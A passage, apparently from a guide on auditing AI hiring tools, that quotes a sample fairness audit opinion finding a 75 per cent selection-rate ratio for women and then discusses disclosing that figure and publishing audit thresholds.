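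*MEASURE 2.11 requires a documented evaluation of fairness and sets no minimum result. From the full decision log, we calculated that the tool forwarded women at 75 per cent of the rate for men. Neither NIST nor the company had set a limit, and we give no opinion on whether this rate is acceptable.*

*This opinion does not cover later versions of the tool, other employers or other types of job.*

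The auditor's verdict is the same as before, but a personnel manager is now much less likely to conclude that the tool is fair. The company will probably object to printing the 75 per cent figure, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use it. The parties should settle whether to print it when they sign the engagement terms, before anyone has calculated the ratio.

If the company publishes only a summary, Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that it is fair. The summary should include the criteria and thresholds in full. A company may have good reasons to hide its test cases or security arrangements, but it rarely has good reasons to hide the thresholds it had to meet.
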